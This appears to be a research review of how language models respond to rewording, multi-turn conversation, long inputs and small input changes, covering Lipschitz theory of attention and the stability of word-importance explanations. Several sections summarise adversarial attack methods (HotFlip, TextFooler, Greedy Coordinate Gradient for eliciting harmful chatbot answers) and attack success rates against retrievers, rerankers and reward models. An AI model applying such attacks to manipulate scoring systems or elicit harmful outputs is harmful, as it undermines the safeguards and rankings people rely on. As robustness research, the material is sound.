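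They then had each model paraphrase the question before answering it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9 to 12 percent while its wrong answers rose from 40 to 68 percent, which is worse for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

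### Two reports of fragility

In medicine, a change of wording could do real harm. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that small changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. Alkaeed tested five older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3 and two medical models of the BERT generation) on 100 multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA, replacing medical terms with synonyms in one condition and restructuring the sentences in another.

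| Model | Valid responses, original | Synonyms | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

A loss of four or five points matters in a clinic, but it is much milder than the warning suggests. The paper does describe one restructured prompt that changed a correct diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema. But not all the replacements preserved the meaning. One changed "auscultation", listening to the body, to "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. The experiment used old models and only 100 questions, so it provides little evidence about the systems that hospitals might buy now.

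Typing errors seem to hurt performance less than restructured sentences do. Alkaeed cites a 2024 test called RAmBLA in which GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed at 0.84 after three single-character errors.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, worked on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each:

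- two paraphrases
- two with irrelevant background added
- two in a different style, such as that of a legal contract
- two with vaguer wording
- two with typing errors and untidy formatting

Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the eleven scores. The best-fitting line was

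mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70, so instructions that led to better answers also led to steadier ones. An instruction whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 averaged about 83.

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law. Part of the pattern follows from the 100-point scale, because eleven scores can average 98 only if none is very low. The scoring method also created some of the spread, because Grok scored the eleven answers side by side and was told to use the full range and give different scores even to subtly different answers. The standard deviation therefore doesn't show how often rewording spoils an answer. It also mixes paraphrases with vaguer requests, which differ slightly in meaning.

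More specific prompts produced steadier answers. When the researchers added technical terms and explicit directions to coding prompts, the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77 to 83. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell by half, but the mean dropped from 79 to 73. Some of the extra stability comes from narrowing the task, since a request to sort a list with QuickSort permits fewer answers than one that doesn't name an algorithm.

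### Stability on a law school admission test

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt had almost no effect. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools, with multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past tests, with three different prompts. Ku simply asked for the answer in one, assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method in another, and demanded only a single letter in the third.

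GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8 percent. No model showed a significant difference on the full set. A non-significant result can mean that a test was too small, so Ku also tested whether the differences were reliably smaller than two percentage points. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, they were smaller in every comparison. For the two smallest models, which scored around 60 percent, Ku could not establish this in any comparison.

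These scores could agree only because they are all close to the maximum. Ku's other experiment helps to distinguish this ceiling effect from real stability, because it reports changes question by question. Ku shuffled the answer options and counted the questions that a model got right in only one of the two orders. The last column below shows the count expected from the model's accuracies if its errors in the two orders were independent.

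| Model | Accuracy, original and shuffled | Questions that changed | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8%, 98.7% | 5 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6%, 98.5% | 7 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9%, 98.0% | 11 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7%, 97.4% | 25 | 50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2%, 97.0% | 32 | 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2%, 93.2% | 64 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2%, 63.1% | 259 | 483 |
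| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7%, 57.5% | 308 | 508 |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 changed on at most about a quarter of the expected number of questions, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain their stability. They tended to miss the same questions in either order. The other five models changed on roughly half the expected number or slightly more. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 was hardly steadier than the small models trained to imitate it, although it changed on 25 questions and they changed on around 300. The counts for the top three are small, and some changes would have occurred without any shuffling. GPT-5, for example, gave the same answer in five runs of an unchanged question only 93 percent of the time.

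The multiple-choice format also helps keep answers stable, because a model can reason quite differently in two runs and still choose the same one of five letters. Similarly, the labels in Suzuki's medical document test usually changed less often than the evidence quoted for them. Ku varied the instructions and the order of the options but not the wording of the questions, so Ku's result doesn't conflict with that of Faghih and colleagues.

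Tests of other formats on recent models are small. *Magenta* (2026) includes a test on paraphrased problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition in which each answer is a number. Accuracy fell from 90.0 to 86.7 percent for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80 to 70 percent for its 7B version. The AIME has 30 problems, so the larger model answered only one fewer correctly, which could also happen if the same wording were repeated.

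In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten moral scenarios. With ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A two-option verdict is also an even coarser measure than a letter from A to E.

### When a change in context ought to change the answer

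A model's answer should sometimes change during a conversation, because later messages can add relevant information. If a patient mentions an allergy in the third message, repeating an earlier drug recommendation may be a mistake. But the recommendation should not change because the patient gave the same facts in a different order, or because the conversation also contains a recipe. Disagreement between answers given in two contexts is a fault only if both contexts contain the same relevant information.

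*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests conversations in which simulated users revise their requests, so the answer should change. Accuracy fell by up to about 30 percent compared with giving the same problems in one message. On software repair tasks, GPT-5.1 often ran out of its 100 permitted tool calls. These models failed to update their answers correctly, which is a different problem from changing them too easily.

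Scores can also drop over a conversation simply because the later questions are harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real exchanges in which patients asked follow-up questions. An automatic judge gave GPT-5's answers an average of 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while GPT-4o's average fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Because the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, these drops don't isolate the effect of the conversation.

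### One request in several messages

The cleanest test keeps the information the same and changes only how it arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One instruction is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting.

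After the fourth message, a model can calculate an answer of 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The fifth message adds that 8 snowballs melt every hour, so the correct answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 hours must revise its answer.

Laban and colleagues compared three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and one piece per message. The list shows whether splitting lost information or whether the new wording caused trouble. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. They tested 15 models, ten times per instruction and condition, in more than 200,000 conversations. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

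| Task | Original | Bulleted list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, models kept 95 percent of their original performance with the list, but their performance fell by 39 percent in the conversation. It fell even though the scoring favoured the conversation, where a model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt, as the 2026 version of Laban and colleagues' paper explains.

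Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability more than doubled. Good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by an average of 50 points.

Judging from the transcripts, this seems to have happened because models tended to offer full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on their own mistaken attempts. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions.

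Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped in conversation. It cut GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but unreliability in conversation stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Rounding differences may explain part of this, since they can change an early reply.

Repeating the information recovered some of the loss. GPT-4o averaged 93 on four of the tasks with the original instruction and 59 in conversation. Having the user repeat all earlier pieces in every message raised the conversation score to 65, and a full restatement at the end raised it to 77. Starting a new conversation with everything in one message should work better, because it leaves out the earlier attempts.

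Real users rarely give one fact at a time, but in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to make results much less reliable. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they never digressed and always gave all the necessary information in the end.

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The average improvement was small, although these models did much better than earlier ones on single-message tests.

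Training aimed at the problem achieved more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait while information was missing, then answer as they would if they had received it all in one message. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent in conversations where the information was split across messages. This suggests that models fail largely because they tend to answer too soon, at least in the simple case where every message adds a detail and none contradicts an earlier one.

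### Irrelevant text and very long inputs

*Wrong and More Confident* reports that inserting an irrelevant passage into questions from a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as the others. The models' answers also varied slightly more across five repetitions when the passage was present.

A long input can be a problem in itself. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that sells database software, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

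Newer models may handle long inputs better, but the evidence is limited. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over networks of facts hidden in very long texts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant but would matter if real. Even the shortest input was at least as long as a long novel, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the models had already lost by that length. The type of filler text, such as essays or computer code, had no clear effect.

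### Whether newer models are steadier

Larger models generally tolerate rewording better. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that answers changed less often as size increased. A long chain of thought before the answer reduced the changes further but did not eliminate them. Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reworded prompts as bulleted lists: three of the weaker models kept only 86 to 92 percent of their original performance, while several of the strongest lost almost nothing.

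This pattern doesn't hold for every task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions fulfils a written instruction. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

Progress in conversation is similarly uneven. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants still use evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 retained 94 percent of its well-supported answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 retained 74 percent. Scale Labs tracks model generations on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Gemini's score nearly doubled from its earliest version to its latest, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 65.7 percent, but GPT-5.1 scored only 0.2 points more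 than GPT-5.

Faghih and colleagues' large item-by-item comparison of written answers includes no model newer than GPT-4.1. The paraphrase tests of newer models cover only ten pairs of moral scenarios and 30 competition problems, too few to establish whether rewording changes their answers less often than older models' answers.

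## How far can a small, chosen change to the input move the output?

In a standard attention layer, a tiny change to the numbers that represent one token can move the output by any amount, provided the other tokens are far enough apart. Normalisation inside real models rules out the most extreme cases, and Transformers tend to learn functions that are insensitive to most small changes. Neither protects a model from someone who searches for a change that does move the output. In tests from 2026, searches that swapped characters or words still fooled small text models most of the time, even after researchers had trained the models to resist such attacks.

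### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. As Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih explain in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021), a function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number K satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for the length of a vector, which is a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant. The function 3x has a constant of 3, while x² has none because it keeps getting steeper.

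Such a constant would give a guarantee against all attacks at once. Suppose every logit has Lipschitz constant K and the top token leads by m. A change of length δ moves each logit by at most Kδ, so it shrinks the lead by at most 2Kδ. The top token therefore stays the same as long as

δ < m / (2K)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews how these limits combine across a network. When one layer feeds another, their combined constant is at most the product of the two constants. Many layers add their input to their output, which raises the limit for a layer from K to 1 + K. Twelve such layers with K = 1 give a limit of 2¹² = 4,096. A lead of 2 then guarantees that the answer stays the same only for input changes shorter than 0.00024. The true constant may be far lower, because the product assumes that the worst cases of all twelve layers occur together.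 But calculating the true constant exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks, and no known method does so efficiently for large networks.

### Why attention has no global limit

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention, which compares tokens by multiplying their vectors, has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The simplest case shows why. Let each token be a single number and set all the learned weights to 1. For the first token, attention multiplies x₁ by every token to get scores, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function and returns the weighted average:

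f₁ = Σⱼ Pⱼxⱼ, where Pⱼ = e^(x₁xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(x₁xₖ)

Take the tokens 0, c and −c. The first token is zero, so all three scores are zero, each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. At this point, the derivative of the output with respect to the first token is the variance of the three tokens plus the first token's own weight:

∂f₁/∂x₁ = (0² + c² + c²)/3 + 1/3 = (1 + 2c²)/3

The derivative is 1 for c = 1 and 67 for c = 10. Since c has no upper limit, no K is large enough for every input.

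If the first token moves from 0 to 0.1, the output moves from 0 to 0.1 when c = 1 and from 0 to 5.8 when c = 10. With c = 10, the scores for the other two tokens become 1 and −1, so their weights change from a third each to 66 and 9 percent. Attention changes sharply here because the weights were evenly split, much as rounding errors matter most when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues that accounts for this and is lower when each token's attention is concentrated on one other token.

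Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that does have a global constant for inputs of a given length. It compares tokens by measuring the distance between their vectors instead of multiplying them. The models discussed below all use the standard form.

### Input size, length and normalisation

Attention becomes Lipschitz continuous again if its inputs cannot be arbitrarily large. Real Transformers meet this condition, because they contain normalisation layers that rescale each token's vector before attention uses it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a limit for n tokens whose vectors are no longer than R:

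Lipschitz constant ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

V and A are matrices built from the layer's learned weights, and the bars around a matrix denote the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Once R is large, doubling the size of the tokens roughly quadruples the limit, and making the text four times as long doubles it.

This is a worst case over all vectors of the permitted size. Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant, the steepness at one particular input, on real text. They tested attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. Steepness grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so it about doubled when a passage was 16 times as long. They also built artificial inputs, with one token's vector in one place and all the others together in another. On these, steepness grew with the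 square root of the length, as fast as the theory permits, so it quadrupled when the input was 16 times as long.

The trained GPT-2 was an exception. Its steepness could grow faster than the square root of the passage length, apparently because longer passages also produced larger token vectors. A limit that treats R as fixed does not account for this.

Normalisation can also make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input. Layer normalisation, the most common kind, divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. If that is 0.01, the division makes differences between the numbers 100 times as large. Designers add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. This also caps the amplification, but the cap can be very high.

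### From vectors to words

An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but can't shift a token's vector by an arbitrarily small amount by editing text. Changing "cat" to "cap", for example, replaces the whole vector with another from the model's fixed vocabulary.

A guarantee for very small changes may therefore cover no other word, and then it would not apply to any edit a person could make. A direction in which the output changes sharply may not lead towards any word either. Castin and colleagues placed their artificial vectors directly in the attention layers, and there may be no text that produces them. Lipschitz results explain how a Transformer can turn a small difference into a large one, but only a test on actual text can show whether a particular model does so for a particular typing error.

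### Why most small changes have little effect

Theory also gives a reason to expect stability. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied functions of strings of n bits and measured their average sensitivity. For a function with two possible outputs,

s(x) = number of single-bit flips that change f(x)

average sensitivity = mean of s(x) over all 2ⁿ strings

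| Function | What it computes | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | n |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | about 0.8√n |
| FIRST | The value of the first bit | 1 |

Transformers learn FIRST and MAJORITY well but struggle with PARITY, where flipping any input bit changes the answer. Their bias toward low-sensitivity functions, whose output rarely changes when one bit flips, is present before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that Transformers with random weights mostly compute functions of very low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older type of network.

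Hahn and Rofin explain this through the weights. A Transformer can represent PARITY, but only with weights so finely balanced that a tiny random change to them ruins the result on long inputs. For wide networks with outputs of 1 and −1, they proved that such a change alters the output by a mean squared amount of at least about

average sensitivity / n

as n grows. For PARITY this is 1 at any length, while for FIRST and MAJORITY it shrinks towards zero. Training is unlikely to find such finely balanced weights. Sensitivity to the input thus implies sensitivity to the weights, which steers Transformers towards less sensitive functions.

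This is consistent with the results on attention, because average sensitivity is a poor guide to the worst case. FIRST has an average sensitivity of 1. In a string of 1,000 bits, flipping a random bit changes the output once in 1,000 tries on average, but an attacker who flips the first bit changes it every time. Some language models seem to behave a little like this. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small subset of their inputs, and that average sensitivity does not fully explain this.

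With MAJORITY, a single flip can reverse the result only when the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by one. In a string of 101 bits, that means a 51 to 50 split, which occurs in about 16 percent of strings. Flipping any of the 51 majority bits then reverses the result. (Hahn and Rofin put the number of such flips at n, but only flips of majority bits have this effect.) With 10,001 bits, only 1.6 percent of strings are that close, but each has 5,001 flips that reverse the result. Hahn and Rofin's theory also implies that layer normalisation must amplify strongly on or next to these nearly tied strings, making the network steeper there.

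Low sensitivity seems to help in ordinary use. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that models with lower sensitivity also tended to be more robust. But *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that when the training inputs contain random errors, the rule that best predicts the output from them is often less sensitive than the true rule, and transformers tend to learn that rule instead of the true one. Most of this theory concerns bit strings, which are much simpler than language.

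### How the two kinds of robustness are related

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives formulas for robustness to small changes and robustness to attack. The first, for a model h that outputs a label, is

R_class(h) = mean over inputs x of [1 if no permitted change alters h(x), otherwise 0]

The permitted changes are those within a chosen distance of x, such as one typing error. A companion measure for generated text, R_stab, replaces the yes-or-no test with the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. The second formula concerns attacks:

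AdvRobustness(f) = 1 − maximum of Risk(a, f) over all attacks a

The risk of an attack is its success rate multiplied by the severity of the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Maloyan presents R_class and R_stab as measures of stability under small changes. Both take the worst permitted change for each input, not the average change, and then average over inputs. Suppose that in 40 of 100 film reviews, three of 1,000 typing errors reverse the verdict, as in the earlier example, and that no typing error affects the other 60. A random error changes the verdict in only 0.12 percent of cases, yet R_class is 0.60. If a reversed verdict has severity 1 and the attacker may make one typing error per review, adversarial robustness is also 0.60. If the attacker may insert whole sentences, adversarial robustness could fall to zero while R_class stays the same.

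Maloyan proved that the two are linked for attacks that stay within the permitted distance:

V(h) ≤ 1 − R_class(h)

V is the share of attacked inputs on which the model produces an undesirable output. In the example, no attack limited to one typing error can succeed on more than 40 percent of reviews. The proof assumes that the model never produces undesirable outputs on unchanged inputs. If it does so on a share β of them, the limit rises by β. The proof does not cover prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the text, because the added instructions exceed the permitted distance. For these attacks, Maloyan proposes a curve fitted to experimental data, which does not provide a guaranteed limit.

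The bound is also hard to use in practice, because calculating R_class requires knowing the worst change for every input. A 20-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or nearly 700 billion billion, so testers have to search for the worst change instead of trying every version.

### Two classic ways to search

HotFlip, from 2018, uses the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. For each possible replacement, the method calculates

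estimated rise in loss = (new vector − old vector) · gradient

and favours the replacement with the highest value. One calculation of the gradient ranks the entire vocabulary, but the attacker needs access to the model's weights. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, from 2023, uses a similar search to find prompts that make chatbots give harmful answers.

TextFooler, from 2020, needs only the model's output probabilities. It ranks the words by influence, using leave-one-out, then goes through them in that order, trying synonyms that fit the grammar and keep the sentence's meaning similar. If no synonym changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. Because this greedy search never reconsiders an earlier replacement, it can miss combinations that would work. Researchers have since adapted such searches to change a model's explanation instead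 of its answer.

The experiment by Chan and colleagues shows how much the quality of the search matters. They measured the average negative log-probability of the next token, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. GPT-2 averaged 3.92 on clean text. Replacing up to 30 percent of the tokens at random raised the average to 8.52. Gradient-guided replacements raised it to 8.91 when the attack used only the gradient's top suggestion at each position, 11.03 when it tested the top 50, and 11.65 when it tested the top 100. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one word with another, and much of the attack's strength came from testing the candidates.

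### Adversarial robustness in 2026

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested models that score texts. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker sorts them more carefully, and a reward model rates answers during chatbot training. An attack succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first, or if an edited bad answer outscores the good one.

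The searches tried up to 256 edited versions per step for up to 512 steps. The simple edits added, deleted or swapped characters and words. For the plausible swaps, another language model proposed words that fitted the context. A further attack inserted unrelated sentences into good texts, and any rise in score counted as a success. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after adversarial training, in which a model also learns from attacked examples. This training combined several kinds of attack.

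| Model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT-base) | 99.7 → 93.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 31.2 → 10.4 |
| Reranker (Qwen3 0.6B) | 94.2 → 80.8 | 97.9 → 94.5 | 93.8 → 92.4 | 21.1 → 0.3 |
| Reward model (Llama 3.2 3B) | 93.3 → 62.7 | 95.3 → 64.7 | 99.3 → 97.0 | 2.3 → 0.03 |

Attacks required more edits after training, even where training did not stop them. Gradient-guided attacks on the reward model needed an average of 94 edits before training and 272 after, counting each failed search as 512. The retriever remained weak, since 24 edits were enough after training, compared with 16 before. Training reduced ordinary performance little or not at all, and the retriever and the reranker improved slightly.

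Dozens or hundreds of edits are not a small change. The attackers also didn't have to preserve the meaning, since they started from irrelevant passages or bad answers. These success rates therefore measure what a persistent attacker can achieve with many edits, not how often one or two typos would be enough. Tamber and colleagues deliberately allowed many edits because lower limits made the models look more robust than they were.

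Protection against one attack often failed to carry over to another. Training against gradient-guided swaps did little to stop inserted sentences. For the reranker, insertions succeeded more often as training against simple edits increased. No method gave complete protection against any attack. The models in this comparison had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

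### How a change spreads through the network

Several studies from 2026 follow a small change from layer to layer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare two prompts with the same meaning through their hidden states, the vectors that the network holds at a given layer. If Δh is the difference between the two hidden states and g is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, then

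change in log-probability ≈ g · Δh

and the size of this estimate is at most ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖. The product works like a Lipschitz limit for a single input.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still grew. Liu and Chu conclude that wording matters so much because language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. An image classifier they tested instead pulled pictures of the same class together.

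Their data support part of this explanation. Within each of the four model families they tested, models with a higher average product also scored worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Forcing the two hidden states to match at one layer also reduced the sensitivity. But the formula keeps only the first term of a series, so it is accurate only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. The output can also change little even when the limit is high. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so the distance between them could not exceed 2. The distances in the language model may grow partly because its vectors contain larger numbers in later layers.

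Liu and Chu also compared types of change in Qwen1.5 4B. Typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by formatting errors such as extra spaces, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Typing errors disrupt the tokens more than light paraphrases do. Alkaeed's medical tests suggested that restructured sentences do more harm than typing errors, but the restructuring was a much larger change than Liu and Chu's paraphrases. Also, a large movement in the hidden states does not always produce a wrong answer.

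Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured the angle between hidden states, which doesn't depend on their size. They added typing errors, scanning errors, homophones and other noise to mathematics problems and found two patterns:

- In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the difference was largest in the early layers, and later layers removed between a fifth and three fifths of it.
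- In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the difference started small, grew with depth and almost never shrank again, except for homophones.

The difference grew more from the early layers to the late ones in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average difference in the last third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.9 times for the 7-billion one and 4.1 times for the 14-billion one.

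The model with the larger internal disturbance kept more of its correct answers. With three further kinds of typing error, the final internal difference in Llama 3 8B was about four to five times that in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still solved 87 to 90 percent of the problems it had solved without the errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60 to 72 percent. This may also explain why the internal difference can grow more in larger models even though they change their answers less often when a question is reworded, as Faghih and colleagues found for Qwen 3. Chan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between measures of output in GPT-2. Replacing 30 percent of tokens changed the generated text about as much as replacing 30 percent of words, but replacing tokens made the model's predictions much worse.

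Labiosa and colleagues then tested at which layers they could restore the correct answer. They ran the model on the noisy problem and replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from the clean problem. In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, this worked best in the early layers and tended to help least in the layers with the largest differences. Only these two of the five models passed a reliability check. Neighbouring layers are also so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent observations.

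Labiosa and colleagues trained small add-on modules as a permanent correction for noise. Modules in the early layers that such tests pointed to did the most damage, because they also disturbed every later layer on clean inputs. Modules in the deepest layers did the least damage, but even these improved only slightly on the unmodified model.

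## Do word-importance explanations survive ordinary noise and retraining?

Word-importance explanations often change under ordinary noise or retraining, even when the model's answer stays the same. In one large test, typing errors and other noise changed the top-ranked word in nearly half of all cases for two small classifiers and in an eighth of cases for larger language models, although measurement problems make the size of that gap uncertain. Retraining can change explanations just as much. When researchers trained the same classifier 200 times, changing only the random seed, the explanations for equally accurate copies often highlighted different words in the same text. The explanations agreed almost perfectly only when a single word decided the class.

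### How often the top word changes

Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, compared two encoders with four decoders. An encoder such as BERT reads a whole text at once, and a small classification layer on top turns the result into a label. A decoder, the kind of model behind chatbots, predicts each token from the earlier ones. To get a label from a decoder, the researchers asked for one in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the possible labels.

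They took 200 texts from each of three datasets: short extracts from film reviews, news items and full-length film reviews. They then altered each text in six ways:

- swapping neighbouring letters
- deleting letters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling nearby words
- translating the text into German and back

Each kind of change had three settings. These altered 5, 10 or 20 percent of the letters or words, except in translation, which always covers the whole text. Testing six models on 18 versions of each of 600 texts gives 64,800 cases.

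The researchers always ranked the words by leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence falls. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top-ranked word changed.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate where the label stayed the same | Cases where the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
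| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

The encoders averaged 0.47 and the decoders 0.125, and the gap remained when the predicted label did not change. The five highest-ranked words were also more stable for the decoders. Their overlap before and after the change was 0.85 to 0.89 for decoders and about 0.6 for encoders, where 1 means the same five words.

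The kind of noise mattered a great deal:

| Change | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Words shuffled | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms or translation | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |

Each kind of change contributed the same number of cases, so the overall averages imply that the flip rates for typing errors were about 0.6 in one group and 0.14 in the other. Deleting and shuffling words therefore account for a little over half of the gap between the two groups, and typing errors account for nearly all the rest. Synonyms barely changed the explanations in either group.

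### What the flip rate counts

Zhang and colleagues describe the flip rate as how often the most important word changes, but their formula compares positions in the text. If the top word is the eleventh of 20 and someone deletes the third, the same word becomes the tenth, and the formula counts a flip. Suppose a model always ranks the original eleventh word first whenever it is present. Deleting one random word would still produce a flip 55 percent of the time, because deleting any of the first eleven words is enough, and deleting four would produce one 97 percent of the time. Shifted positions could therefore explain much of the encoders' flip rate of 0.834.

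They do not explain why the decoders reached only 0.198 under the same formula, but tied scores might. A very confident model may return the same probability, to the last available digit, whichever word is removed. Every word then scores zero, and the researchers' rule for ties selects the leftmost word. That word is in position one both before and after the change, so an explanation with no information would look perfectly stable. The paper does not report how often words tied.

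The software may have compared the words themselves, regardless of the formula, but a decoder flip rate of about 0.14 does not fit that explanation. If it compared words, a stable top word would flip when the noise deleted it, in about 12 percent of cases, and the decoders' 0.198 would be a good result. But any typing error in the top word would also count as a flip, and at the three settings used, a six-letter word contains an error about half the time on average.

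The translation results are odd under either reading. Translating a long review into German and back normally changes its wording and length, yet the top-ranked word almost never changed. The translation may have left many texts nearly unaltered.

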